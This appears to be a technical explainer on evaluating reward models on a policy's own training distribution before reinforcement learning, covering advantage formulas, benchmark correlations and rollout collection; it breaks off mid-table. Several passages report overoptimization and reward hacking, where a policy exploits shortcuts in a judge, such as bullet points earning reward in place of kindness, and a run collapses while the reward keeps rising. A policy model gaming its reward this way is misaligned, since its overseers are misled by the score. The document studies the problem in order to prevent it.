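# Evaluating reward models on the training distribution before reinforcement learning

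## What a reward model does during training and how it is usually tested

A reward model gives a score to an answer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The term covers any learned scorer in that role, whether it is a network that outputs only a number, a language model that grades answers as a judge, or a learned verifier that estimates whether a solution is correct. The language model being trained is called the policy, and each complete answer or action sequence it samples for a prompt is called a rollout.

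A team has to choose a reward model before starting a training run, which can take hundreds of GPU-hours. Teams often pick one from near the top of a public benchmark's leaderboard. However, the benchmark measures how a reward model scores other language models' answers, mostly to prompts the team will never train on. The alternative, screening, is to score the team's own policy's answers to its own training prompts with every candidate reward model, and to use the results to reject, repair or rank the candidates before any training run.

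### One step of training

Reinforcement learning comes third in the pipeline that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers. They then train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as the better. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at

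$$p = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Only the difference $r_1 - r_2$ matters in this expression, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. In the third stage the policy, which begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model, trains against the reward model.

In each step of that stage, the training algorithm draws a batch of prompts, and the policy samples a group of rollouts for each prompt. The reward model scores every rollout. The algorithm uses the scores to compute an advantage for each rollout, a number that measures how much better or worse it did than the others in its group. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, with larger changes for advantages further from zero. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated policy.

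The training runs in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) last 200 to 600 steps, with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt at each step. The reward model therefore gives 512 scores per step and more than 100,000 in the shortest run. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) samples many more rollouts per prompt, with 64 for each question.

Most recipes for training on human preferences also hold the policy near its starting point. They subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy. In the version that Ahmadian and colleagues give, the training score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

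$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, the two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities of the answer under the current and the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. At the first step the two policies are identical and the penalty is zero. Later it grows, though not always by much. With $\beta = 0.005$, the value in the runs of Wang and colleagues, an answer that has become about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.05 points. Some teams do without the penalty altogether; according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many recipes for reasoning models turn it off.

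### From scores to advantages

Two algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, compute the advantage from the group itself. (The older algorithm PPO, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate what score to expect.) RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out. It compares each score with the mean of the other scores in the group:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j,$$

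where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s_r$ their standard deviation.

RLOO includes the KL penalty in the score before this calculation, while GRPO adds it to the training loss instead.

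Without the penalty, a group of four rollouts with scores of 0.9, 2.7, 3.3 and 5.1 has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Rollout | Score | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 2.3 | +2.8 | +1.4 |

Both algorithms push rollout 4 up and rollout 1 down, and barely change the two in the middle. The choice of baseline hardly matters, because the RLOO advantage is the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3. The learning rate can absorb that constant, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows. The main difference is that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. The standard deviation of 1.5 above comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by four; code that divides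 by three would get 1.73 and slightly smaller advantages.

Now add 10 to every score in the group. The means rise by 10 as well, and no advantage changes. The reason is plain once the RLOO formula is rewritten as an average of differences:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (r_i - r_j).$$

For rollout 4, the differences are 4.2, 2.4 and 1.8, and their average is 2.8. GRPO rescales the same differences. Only the differences among scores for the same prompt drive the update, so a reward model can give high scores to every answer about cooking and low scores to every answer about algebra without affecting what the policy learns from either prompt. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and, as *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out for GRPO, the group gives no learning signal.

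During training, a reward model therefore only has to tell apart the answers that one policy gives to the same prompt, for prompts in the training set. The training distribution consists of these prompts and the current policy's answers to them. Each update changes the policy and therefore its answers, while the prompts stay fixed. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of its method that keeps retraining the reward model on new samples from the policy, on the grounds that an old reward model may no longer be good enough for the current policy.

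### The usual test

Public benchmarks test a reward model without training anything. Benchmark developers choose a fixed set of prompts, collect answers from a range of language models, and mark one answer to each prompt as the best. The reward model scores the answers, and its result is the share of prompts for which the marked answer gets the highest score.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines pairwise accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model's scores put in the same order as true quality. It does not depend on the size of the differences in score or quality. The definition does not specify which prompts or pairs to use, so the same reward model can have a different accuracy for each choice.

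*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark whose design shaped later practice. Each test item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the chosen answer the higher score, so random scores would be right half the time. The main set has 2,985 items in four sections, which cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. A fifth section, made up of older test sets, counts half as much as each of the others. Many items pair an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, or correct code with code that has a bug. The best open reward model in the original paper already scored 89.0.

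*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first RewardBench, and existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on it. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains. In five of them (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, uses prompts with many correct answers, such as a request for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers' scores. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

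The four-answer format is adapted from best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This method uses the reward model without changing the language model's weights.

Researchers now commonly report several benchmarks together. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for instance, evaluates reward models on six benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench, and averages the results. Each reward model still gets a single score, regardless of which policy it will train.

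### Where the test and the training run differ

The prompts are the most visible difference between a general benchmark and a training set. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from real conversations between people and chatbots, which suits a general test. Training sets are often narrower. For example, the reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* used only mathematics questions, around 144,000 in total. Mathematics makes up 183 of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 and one sixth of the final score, so for a run like this, five sixths of the score would measure performance on other tasks.

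The answers in RewardBench 2 come from 20 language models, whereas all the rollouts in a training group come from one policy. Malik and colleagues used many models partly because they had found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on. Rollouts from one policy are likely to resemble each other far more than an answer from GPT-4 Turbo resembles one from Alpaca 7B. RewardBench 2 comes closest to this situation in its domain for precise instructions, where all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. The errors also differ. For part of the factuality domain, the researchers instructed a model to insert subtle errors, while a training group contains only unprompted ones. When they compared ways to build that domain, unprompted errors were the hardest for reward models to catch.

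*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes the same gap for evaluations of language models in general. An off-policy evaluation uses a fixed set of answers, while an on-policy evaluation uses the model's own, and the two can disagree when the answers follow different distributions. Razin and colleagues apply the point to reward models. During training, a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts. If these prompts and answers differ substantially from those in the benchmark, the accuracy measured on the benchmark may be misleading.

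"Better" can also mean different things. In one domain of RewardBench 2, the better response is free of factual errors. In another it follows a stated constraint, and in the safety domain it follows a particular set of rules on when a model should refuse. Malik and colleagues left out several categories of request, such as subjective matters, because developers disagree on how a model should respond. A team may well have a firm view on those requests. It may also want short answers, or code that passes its own tests, so a reward model can match the benchmark's labels but not the team's.

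The last difference is in how the score is used. Suppose that in the group of four above, only rollout 3, with a score of 3.3, is correct. A best-of-4 test counts this as a failure because rollout 4 scored higher, while a pairwise test gives partial credit because the correct answer beats two of the three wrong ones. RLOO raises the probability of the wrong rollout 4 with seven times the weight it gives to the correct one. Now suppose instead that rollout 4 is correct and that rollouts 1 and 2 swap scores. The swap changes neither test result, but in training the strongest downward push now falls on a different answer.

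Best-of-n sampling also picks its winner only once, whereas training updates the policy over hundreds of steps, each acting on answers that earlier updates have changed. A small but consistent error, such as an extra 0.2 points for answers with headings, would seldom change the result of a benchmark item whose answers are far apart in quality, but over a whole run it can fill the policy's answers with headings. At worst, training ends in overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Malik and colleagues caution against simply taking the top model from their leaderboard for this kind of training.

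Suppose a team is about to train a policy and has three candidate reward models. Candidate A is at the top of a public leaderboard, B is in the middle and C is at the bottom, but the leaderboard uses prompts and answers that are not part of the planned run. The team has also saved 16 rollouts from the starting policy for each of 200 training prompts, or 3,200 in all. It can score these rollouts with all three candidates to see how each one scores the policy's own answers. This takes 9,600 scores, fewer than the reward model would give in the first 20 steps of a run at the settings of Wang and colleagues.

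## What public rankings predict and what they miss

Candidate A's place at the top of the leaderboard helps the team only if reward models with higher benchmark scores also produce better policies. Researchers test this by training a copy of the same policy with each of several reward models and measuring the quality of the trained policies. They then compute the correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the policies' quality. Most report Pearson's $r$, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Its square, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in policy quality that a straight line can account for. Spearman's $\rho$ applies the same calculation to ranks.

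### The first tests

Two papers from October 2024 started this line of research. One of them, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), used a synthetic test in which a trusted reward model, instead of human judgement, defined the true quality of each answer. It found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and the strength of the correlation depended on how the researchers measured accuracy.

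Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They chose popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, and limited the number to nine because of the cost. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them all. For each reward model, the researchers built a set of answer pairs, with its top-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer of random rank as the rejected one. They trained a copy of Llama on each set with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones and does not sample new answers during training. Finally, they put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected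 12,190 votes on these models and a few baselines.

The choice of reward model made a clear difference. The best policy reached an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, while the starting Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. One of the four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest reward model in the test. Athene-RM-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, produced the second-best policy. Among these top reward models, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and how users rated the resulting policies.

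Frick and colleagues also looked for better predictors, using their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. The best was accuracy on 16,038 pairs of answers with human votes, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The pairs came from 20 language models, so the researchers could also use each reward model to rank the 20 and compare its ranking with the human one. How well the two rankings matched had almost no correlation with the outcome. The researchers suggest that a ranking of whole models is too coarse a measure, whereas accuracy counts individual pairs.

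DPO makes this a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, because each reward model scored the starting model's answers once and never scored answers from a policy already trained to raise its scores. The researchers warn that an algorithm such as PPO may require a reward model with different properties.

### Where benchmark scores do predict results

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 against both best-of-n sampling and PPO. For best-of-n, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write 16 answers to each question in seven test sets, which covered skills such as mathematics, coding, answering factual questions and following instructions. They then calculated the test score that each reward model's top choices would earn. Because this required no policy training, they could include 113 reward models. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and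 the average result was 0.87. Scores on individual domains were also informative, and the mathematics score predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

The correlation of 0.87 depends on the set-up. The researchers first generated answers with stronger language models, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice among them revealed little about a reward model. They settled on Tulu 3 8B SFT because its answers varied more in quality. They also used reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

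For PPO, the researchers trained 17 copies of the same Tulu model, each with a different reward model. The prompts came from the Tulu models' preference training data. The researchers measured each trained policy by its average score on nine tasks, on which the Tulu model averaged 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
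| Same lineage as the policy, decent | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The researchers trained the reward models in the second row on data with the preferences flipped. A team that checked their benchmark scores beforehand would have avoided all three. The model that scored 6.1, far below the 25 expected from random choice, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. The one that scored 22.1 left it almost unchanged at 54.2, and the one that scored 41.4 raised it modestly to 56.4.

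Malik and colleagues report that a run of RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and half an hour for one with 70 billion. Every developer uses the same prompts and answers, so outsiders can check a claimed score and compare it with more than 100 others, which they can't do with a test on a team's private rollouts. A public leaderboard is therefore a good way to cut a long list of reward models to a short one, and for best-of-n use it may be all a team needs.

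Published domain scores improve the short list. On the leaderboard in the original paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fifth overall with 79.5, behind a Skywork reward model at 84.1, but in mathematics Gemini scored 89.8 and the Skywork model 77.6. A team that plans to train only on mathematics should start from the mathematics scores. Averaging several general benchmarks adds less than it might seem to, because their scores largely agree. Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with four other sets of benchmark scores, including those from the first RewardBench.

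### What happens among good reward models

In the first row of the table, benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the results after PPO differ by only 1.2. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model with a benchmark score of 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. The model with the lowest benchmark score, 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, slightly above the 59.8 from the model with the highest benchmark score. In the published figures, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.88 across all 12 reward models in the first two rows, but −0.26 across the nine decent ones alone.

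That negative value probably means little, because differences this small may be mostly chance. Two of the nine have the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of training passes in the paper's list, yet their policies ended at 59.5 and 60.3, a gap that covers two thirds of the range. Malik and colleagues reasonably infer that the benchmark separates bad reward models from usable ones, and that PPO results flatten out above that level. Their method may have made the results look flatter than they would in practice. They report the best checkpoint (a saved state of the policy during training) over several settings, so a reward model that ruined the policy late in the run would still be scored on the policy's best checkpoint.

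The loss was much larger when the reward model and the policy had different lineages. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same pre-trained Llama model, but different developers trained them further in different ways. Three of the 17 reward models started from Llama Instruct. They had the three highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the three best results in best-of-16 sampling. But after PPO, the policies trained with them averaged between 54.5 and 56.4, and the highest-scoring reward model improved the policy by just 0.4 points.

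The training data cannot explain this, because the experiment compares Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models trained on the same data. One Llama-based reward model, trained on the Tulu preference data, scored 69.5 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 56.4. Two Tulu-based reward models trained with the same data and settings scored 60.0 and 58.9 on the benchmark, but their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. With a larger mixture of data, the Llama-based reward models scored 72.6 and 72.1 and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8, while the Tulu-based one scored 68.0 and its policy scored 60.4. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325.

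Prompts also mattered. Two Tulu-based reward models were trained only on Skywork, a different preference dataset whose prompts did not match those in the PPO run. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, below all nine in the first row.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad models, which few teams would consider, it is −0.72 because of these five mismatched models. Other benchmarks would have misled a team in the same way. On the first RewardBench, the five mismatched models scored between 87.1 and 89.3, while none of the other 12 scored above 85.9.

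Nobody has shown why lineage matters so much. A reward model's slight preference for answers from the model it was built on may play a part, but Malik and colleagues did not show that it causes the loss. The evidence comes from only three reward models and one policy. The experiment left out reward models from unrelated families, such as Qwen, because PPO is complicated to run when the reward model and the policy split text into tokens differently. Malik and colleagues recommend using a high-ranking reward model's training data and settings to train a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

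### Benchmarks built for the target task

If mismatched prompts weaken the link, a benchmark made for the task should predict results better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, compared a general benchmark with one made for their task, which was to train a policy that answers appropriately for users in different cultures. The general benchmark, M-RewardBench, is a translation of RewardBench, so it tests general skills in many languages. The researchers built the
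other, CARB, which has 8,576 test items on ten cultures. Its questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms, and a reward model has to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four.

They then trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT with GRPO on a multilingual set of prompts, once with each of 17 reward models, and tested the resulting policies on three test sets of cultural knowledge and behaviour. The relationship between the reward models' M-RewardBench results and the policies' performance was not statistically significant, with $r^2$ below 0.1. For CARB, $r^2$ was above 0.6, a correlation of at least 0.77.

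M-RewardBench was also a weak predictor of best-of-16 results in a separate test with 20 reward models, while CARB was a strong one. RewardBench 2's success at predicting best-of-n results may therefore not carry over to tasks that differ greatly from its own and use different criteria.

CARB's advantage came from its questions and its standard of quality. Its answers came from 24 language models, as a general benchmark's would, rather than from the policy in training. Part of the advantage may also come from using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, both to help write CARB's questions and to grade the policies' answers in two of the three final tests. Even so, the difference between 0.1 and 0.6 is large, and both benchmarks were tested on the same 17 training runs.

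A benchmark that matches the intended use more closely may still be a weak predictor of policy performance. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers that are both good by general standards, but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. They used six reward models to train a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with PPO. The Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and policy rank was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalization benchmarks. This is still low, and with only six reward models it could easily be chance.

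### Equal accuracy, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which matching the data would not have helped unless the test had looked at more than the final verdict. The paper studies generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. It compares Qwen3-14B, a general model used as a judge, with RRM-32B, a model trained specifically for judging. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

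| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Right verdict, wrong reason: Qwen3-14B | Right verdict, wrong reason: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Each judge then provided the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO, under identical settings. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model and gave a reward of +1 if it judged the policy's answer better and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score on tests of science and mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation eventually rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B as the judge, the average score collapsed. This was a clear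 case of overoptimization, but it was not visible in the judges' benchmark scores or the reward curve.

The last two columns give Lai and colleagues' proposed explanation. In their illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies but gives its bullet points as the reason. This judge gets full marks on a fixed benchmark, but in training the policy can earn the same reward with bullet points and no kindness.

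To measure this, the researchers had Gemini-3-Pro, a language model from Google, write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive factor. They call the share of correct verdicts that fail this check spurious correctness. Their F-Score counts a pair only when both the verdict and the reason are right:

$$\text{F-Score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness}).$$

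On HelpSteer3, this gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B, so a near tie becomes a gap of 14 points. Across the reward models in the study, the F-Score's correlation with the quality of the trained policy was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

The contrast is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Lai and colleagues do not state how many reward models they included in the correlations, and some were their own, trained specifically to give the right verdict for the right reason. They list final scores for six policies, leaving out the one trained with RRM-32B. Across those six, policy quality correlates at 0.65 to 0.81 with accuracy and at 0.81 to 0.92 with the F-Score. The F-Score's correlation is still stronger, but much of its published lead depends on the runs not listed, including the one that collapsed.

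One of the six also goes against it. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts without checking its reasons, its F-Score on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the score of the policy trained with it rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. A wrong reason therefore does not always hurt the policy. The check also works only for judges that write down their reasons. If a reward model outputs only a number, a team would have to find its shortcuts by changing the answers and seeing how the scores change.

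### Three explanations for a weak link

One possible cause is mismatched data. The comparison between CARB and M-RewardBench is the best evidence for this, because only the benchmark changed. The results for the two reward models trained on Skywork data also support it. The mismatch can be in the standard of quality as well as in the prompts and answers. Frick and colleagues used two sets of test items. One had pairs of answers from 20 models, judged by human votes. In the other, one language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and an automatic check marked them as correct or incorrect. The second set looks much more like a training group, but the human-vote pairs better predicted the outcome, which was itself a human vote. A team that labels rollouts from its own policy by the wrong standard may therefore gain little.

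Another cause is statistical. Suppose policy quality $y$ really does rise with benchmark score $x$, so that $y = a + bx + e$, where $e$ is noise that has nothing to do with the benchmark. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{b\,s_x}{\sqrt{b^2 s_x^2 + s_e^2}},$$

where $s_x$ and $s_e$ are the standard deviations of the scores and of the noise. If $r$ is 0.87 over a broad set of reward models, it falls to about 0.51 for a set with a third of the spread in benchmark scores and to about 0.17 for a tenth. The benchmark has not become worse; the reward models are simply too alike for it to separate them. This could account for part of the low correlation for accuracy in the work of Lai and colleagues, whose reward models all lie between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. It also applies to the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues picked from the top of RewardBench, although it cannot by itself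 turn a positive relationship into a negative one, except by chance.

This explanation doesn't help a team choosing from a short list of reward models. Those models have already passed a first filter, so the correlation that matters is the one within the narrow range. A narrow range also doesn't explain the results for the nine decent reward models in the PPO experiment. Their scores spanned almost 19 points, but the PPO results levelled off.

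The last explanation is that accuracy is the wrong quantity to measure, however well the data match. The strongest evidence comes from the Llama-based reward models. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same model they used as the starting point for PPO. These reward models were the best at picking good answers from the policy's own samples, yet they produced some of the weakest policies. This may be partly because the best-of-16 test and PPO used different prompts. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a reward model which finds the best answer in a group will also train well. Razin and colleagues show that the distances between scores, which best-of-n sampling ignores, can affect the speed of learning independently of accuracy. RRM-32B's collapse also fits this explanation, since its shortcuts did little harm to its accuracy on fixed answers.

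Each explanation has a different remedy. If the data are mismatched, the team needs its own prompts, rollouts and labels. If the candidates fall within a narrow range, the team can add test items to make small differences visible, or accept that two candidates are tied. If accuracy is the wrong quantity, higher accuracy will not help, and the team has to measure other properties of the scores.

In the invented example, the team can use the leaderboard to drop candidate C if C barely beats random choice. Last place alone is not enough reason to drop it, because a reward model almost 19 points below the leader did just as well in PPO. The team should also find out which language model candidate A was built on, because if A and the policy have different lineages, A could rank first and still produce the worst result of the three. The team still needs to score its stored rollouts before it can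 choose between A and B.

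## Collecting rollouts and reference labels for the test

Stored rollouts show how a reward model will behave in training only if they resemble the rollouts of the planned run. Using them to tell which candidate reward model is better also requires reference labels that are mostly right. A mistake at this stage affects every later calculation, and those calculations are unlikely to reveal it.

### Choosing the prompts

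A random draw from the training prompts is the safest start. The first 200 lines of a data file may all come from one source, and people who pick prompts by hand tend to pick unusual ones. If the training set mixes several types of prompt, the team can draw a stratified sample by fixing the number of prompts of each type and then drawing at random within each type. If the training set in the invented example is 50% mathematics, 30% code and 20% writing, a proportional sample of 200 has 100 mathematics prompts, 60 code prompts and 40 writing prompts.

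Forty prompts give only a rough result for writing. If a candidate's pairwise accuracy, calculated separately for each prompt, has a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval for the writing prompts is ±7.7 points. The team can draw 100 writing prompts instead, which narrows it to ±4.9, but these prompts would then make up 38% of the sample. To restore the right proportions, it weights each type by its share of the training set:

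$$\hat a = \sum_k w_k \hat a_k, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat a) = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2 s_k^2}{n_k}},$$

where $w_k$ is the share of type $k$ in the training set, $\hat a_k$ is the mean accuracy on that type, $s_k$ is the standard deviation of per-prompt accuracy and $n_k$ is the number of prompts.

The sample should leave out any prompt that a candidate reward model was trained on, since the model may do better on familiar prompts. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes removing every test example that overlapped with the training data. Wang and colleagues likewise kept their evaluation prompts out of the training data of every reward model. A team that downloads its candidates can exclude these prompts only if the developers have published their training data.

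Sometimes a large part of the planned training set overlaps with a candidate's data. Removing all of the overlap would leave an unrepresentative sample, and having trained on those prompts would help the candidate in the run. It is better to keep the overlapping prompts as a separate type and report the candidate's accuracy on them separately.

Some teams also use part of their labels to calibrate or repair a candidate. They should split the data by prompt, keeping all answers to a prompt in the same part, because otherwise the test partly measures memorization. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits one of its datasets this way.

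### Sampling the rollouts

The rollouts should come from the exact checkpoint that training will start from, because a related model, or an earlier version of the same one, may write differently enough to change the result. Xie and colleagues built a small judge on Qwen3-1.7B to decide whether answers meet stated criteria. They measured its agreement with GPT-4o in macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The same judge's score fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on an extended set with answers from two other language models.

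The sampling settings matter as much as the weights. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from each starting policy, with the chat template, a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. At a temperature of zero, the 16 answers to a prompt would be nearly identical, and the team would learn nothing about how a candidate reward model separates them. A low temperature also makes results more stable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature for that purpose. The length limit determines how many answers stop mid-sentence, and between 2.8% and 3.8% of Wang and colleagues' answers reached it. With a longer limit, the reward models would have scored complete answers too long to occur in training.

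The chat template, the fixed wrapping of role labels and markers that a chat model expects around each message, is the easiest setting to get wrong. Wang and colleagues first sampled without it. They then measured the average drop in a reward model's score when they deleted a feature, such as headings, and kept every other character. The drops measured on these samples were 2.6 to 3.8 times too large, and the researchers discarded all measurements based on the samples.

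This mistake would make a true effect of 0.20 appear as anything from 0.52 to 0.76. Dividing every effect by three would not repair the data, because the factor varied. The mistake could even reverse the order of two features with true effects of 0.20 and 0.25, if it multiplied the first by 3.8 and the second by 2.6. The team would not notice the mistake from the scores alone, because a reward model gives a number to any text.

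A short dry run of the training code catches most such errors. The team runs one step without updating the policy, saves the rollouts, and compares them with the stored ones. The input tokens for a given prompt should be identical. The average answer length and the share of answers that reach the length limit should agree to within sampling error.

The reward models need the same care, since each has its own input format. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* tested each baseline reward model with and without a reference answer and reported the better result. If a team screens a candidate reward model in one format but trains with the other, the reward it tested is different from the one it uses in training.

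A team can use logs of an earlier run instead of sampling new rollouts if the run started from the same checkpoint with the same template and settings, and if the team takes only the first few steps. At 64 prompts per step, four steps contain 256 groups from a policy that has barely changed. Later steps are less suitable because the policy has changed more. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, the incentive to use formatting had changed in size by step 400, and in some cases in direction.

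Even early logs can mislead if incomplete. Some training code drops groups in which every rollout got the same score, so the remaining groups over-represent prompts on which the old reward model gave the rollouts different scores. A log that keeps only the best rollout of each group is useless for this test.

### What to store

The team should store enough data for a new candidate reward model to score the same rollouts months later. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends JSONL, a text format with one record per line, and lists the fields that let a team apply a changed reward without repeating the run. The list below adapts that advice to screening.

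| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Prompt identifier, full text and type | Grouping, stratifying and resampling |
| Exact input tokens after the template | Finding template errors |
| Full answer, with tool calls and tool results | Input for any new candidate |
| Checkpoint, training step and random seed | Identifying the policy |
| Temperature, length limit and other sampling settings | Deciding whether the rollouts are stale |
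| Log-probability of each token | Calculating KL divergence later |
| Flags for cut-off answers and parsing errors | Separating technical failures from bad answers |
| Every score, with the reward model's version and input format | Comparing old and new candidates |
| Every label, with its source and the instructions used | Auditing and replacing labels |

Verma suggests storing only a digest of tool results to save space. That is enough for an audit, but a reward model that reads tool results needs their full text. Space is rarely a problem for a screening set. At 500 tokens per answer, 3,200 rollouts contain 1.6 million tokens, or less than 10 megabytes of text.

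Incomplete records make later disagreements hard to settle. Verma evaluated one checkpoint of a search agent twice on samples of 500 questions, and got 30.8% accuracy the first time and about 23.1% the second. He has not established which figure is right, so he makes no claim about the agent's average accuracy.

### Choosing the reference labels

The test needs reference labels that show which of the policy's answers are better. The four usual sources of these labels differ in price and in the mistakes they make.

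| Source of labels | Cost for 3,200 rollouts | Coverage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | Computing time | Tasks with a checkable result | Misread formats, weak tests |
| Stronger judge | 3,200 model calls | Almost any task | Matters of degree, such as clarity |
| Panel of three judges | 9,600 model calls | Almost any task | Mistakes that all three share |
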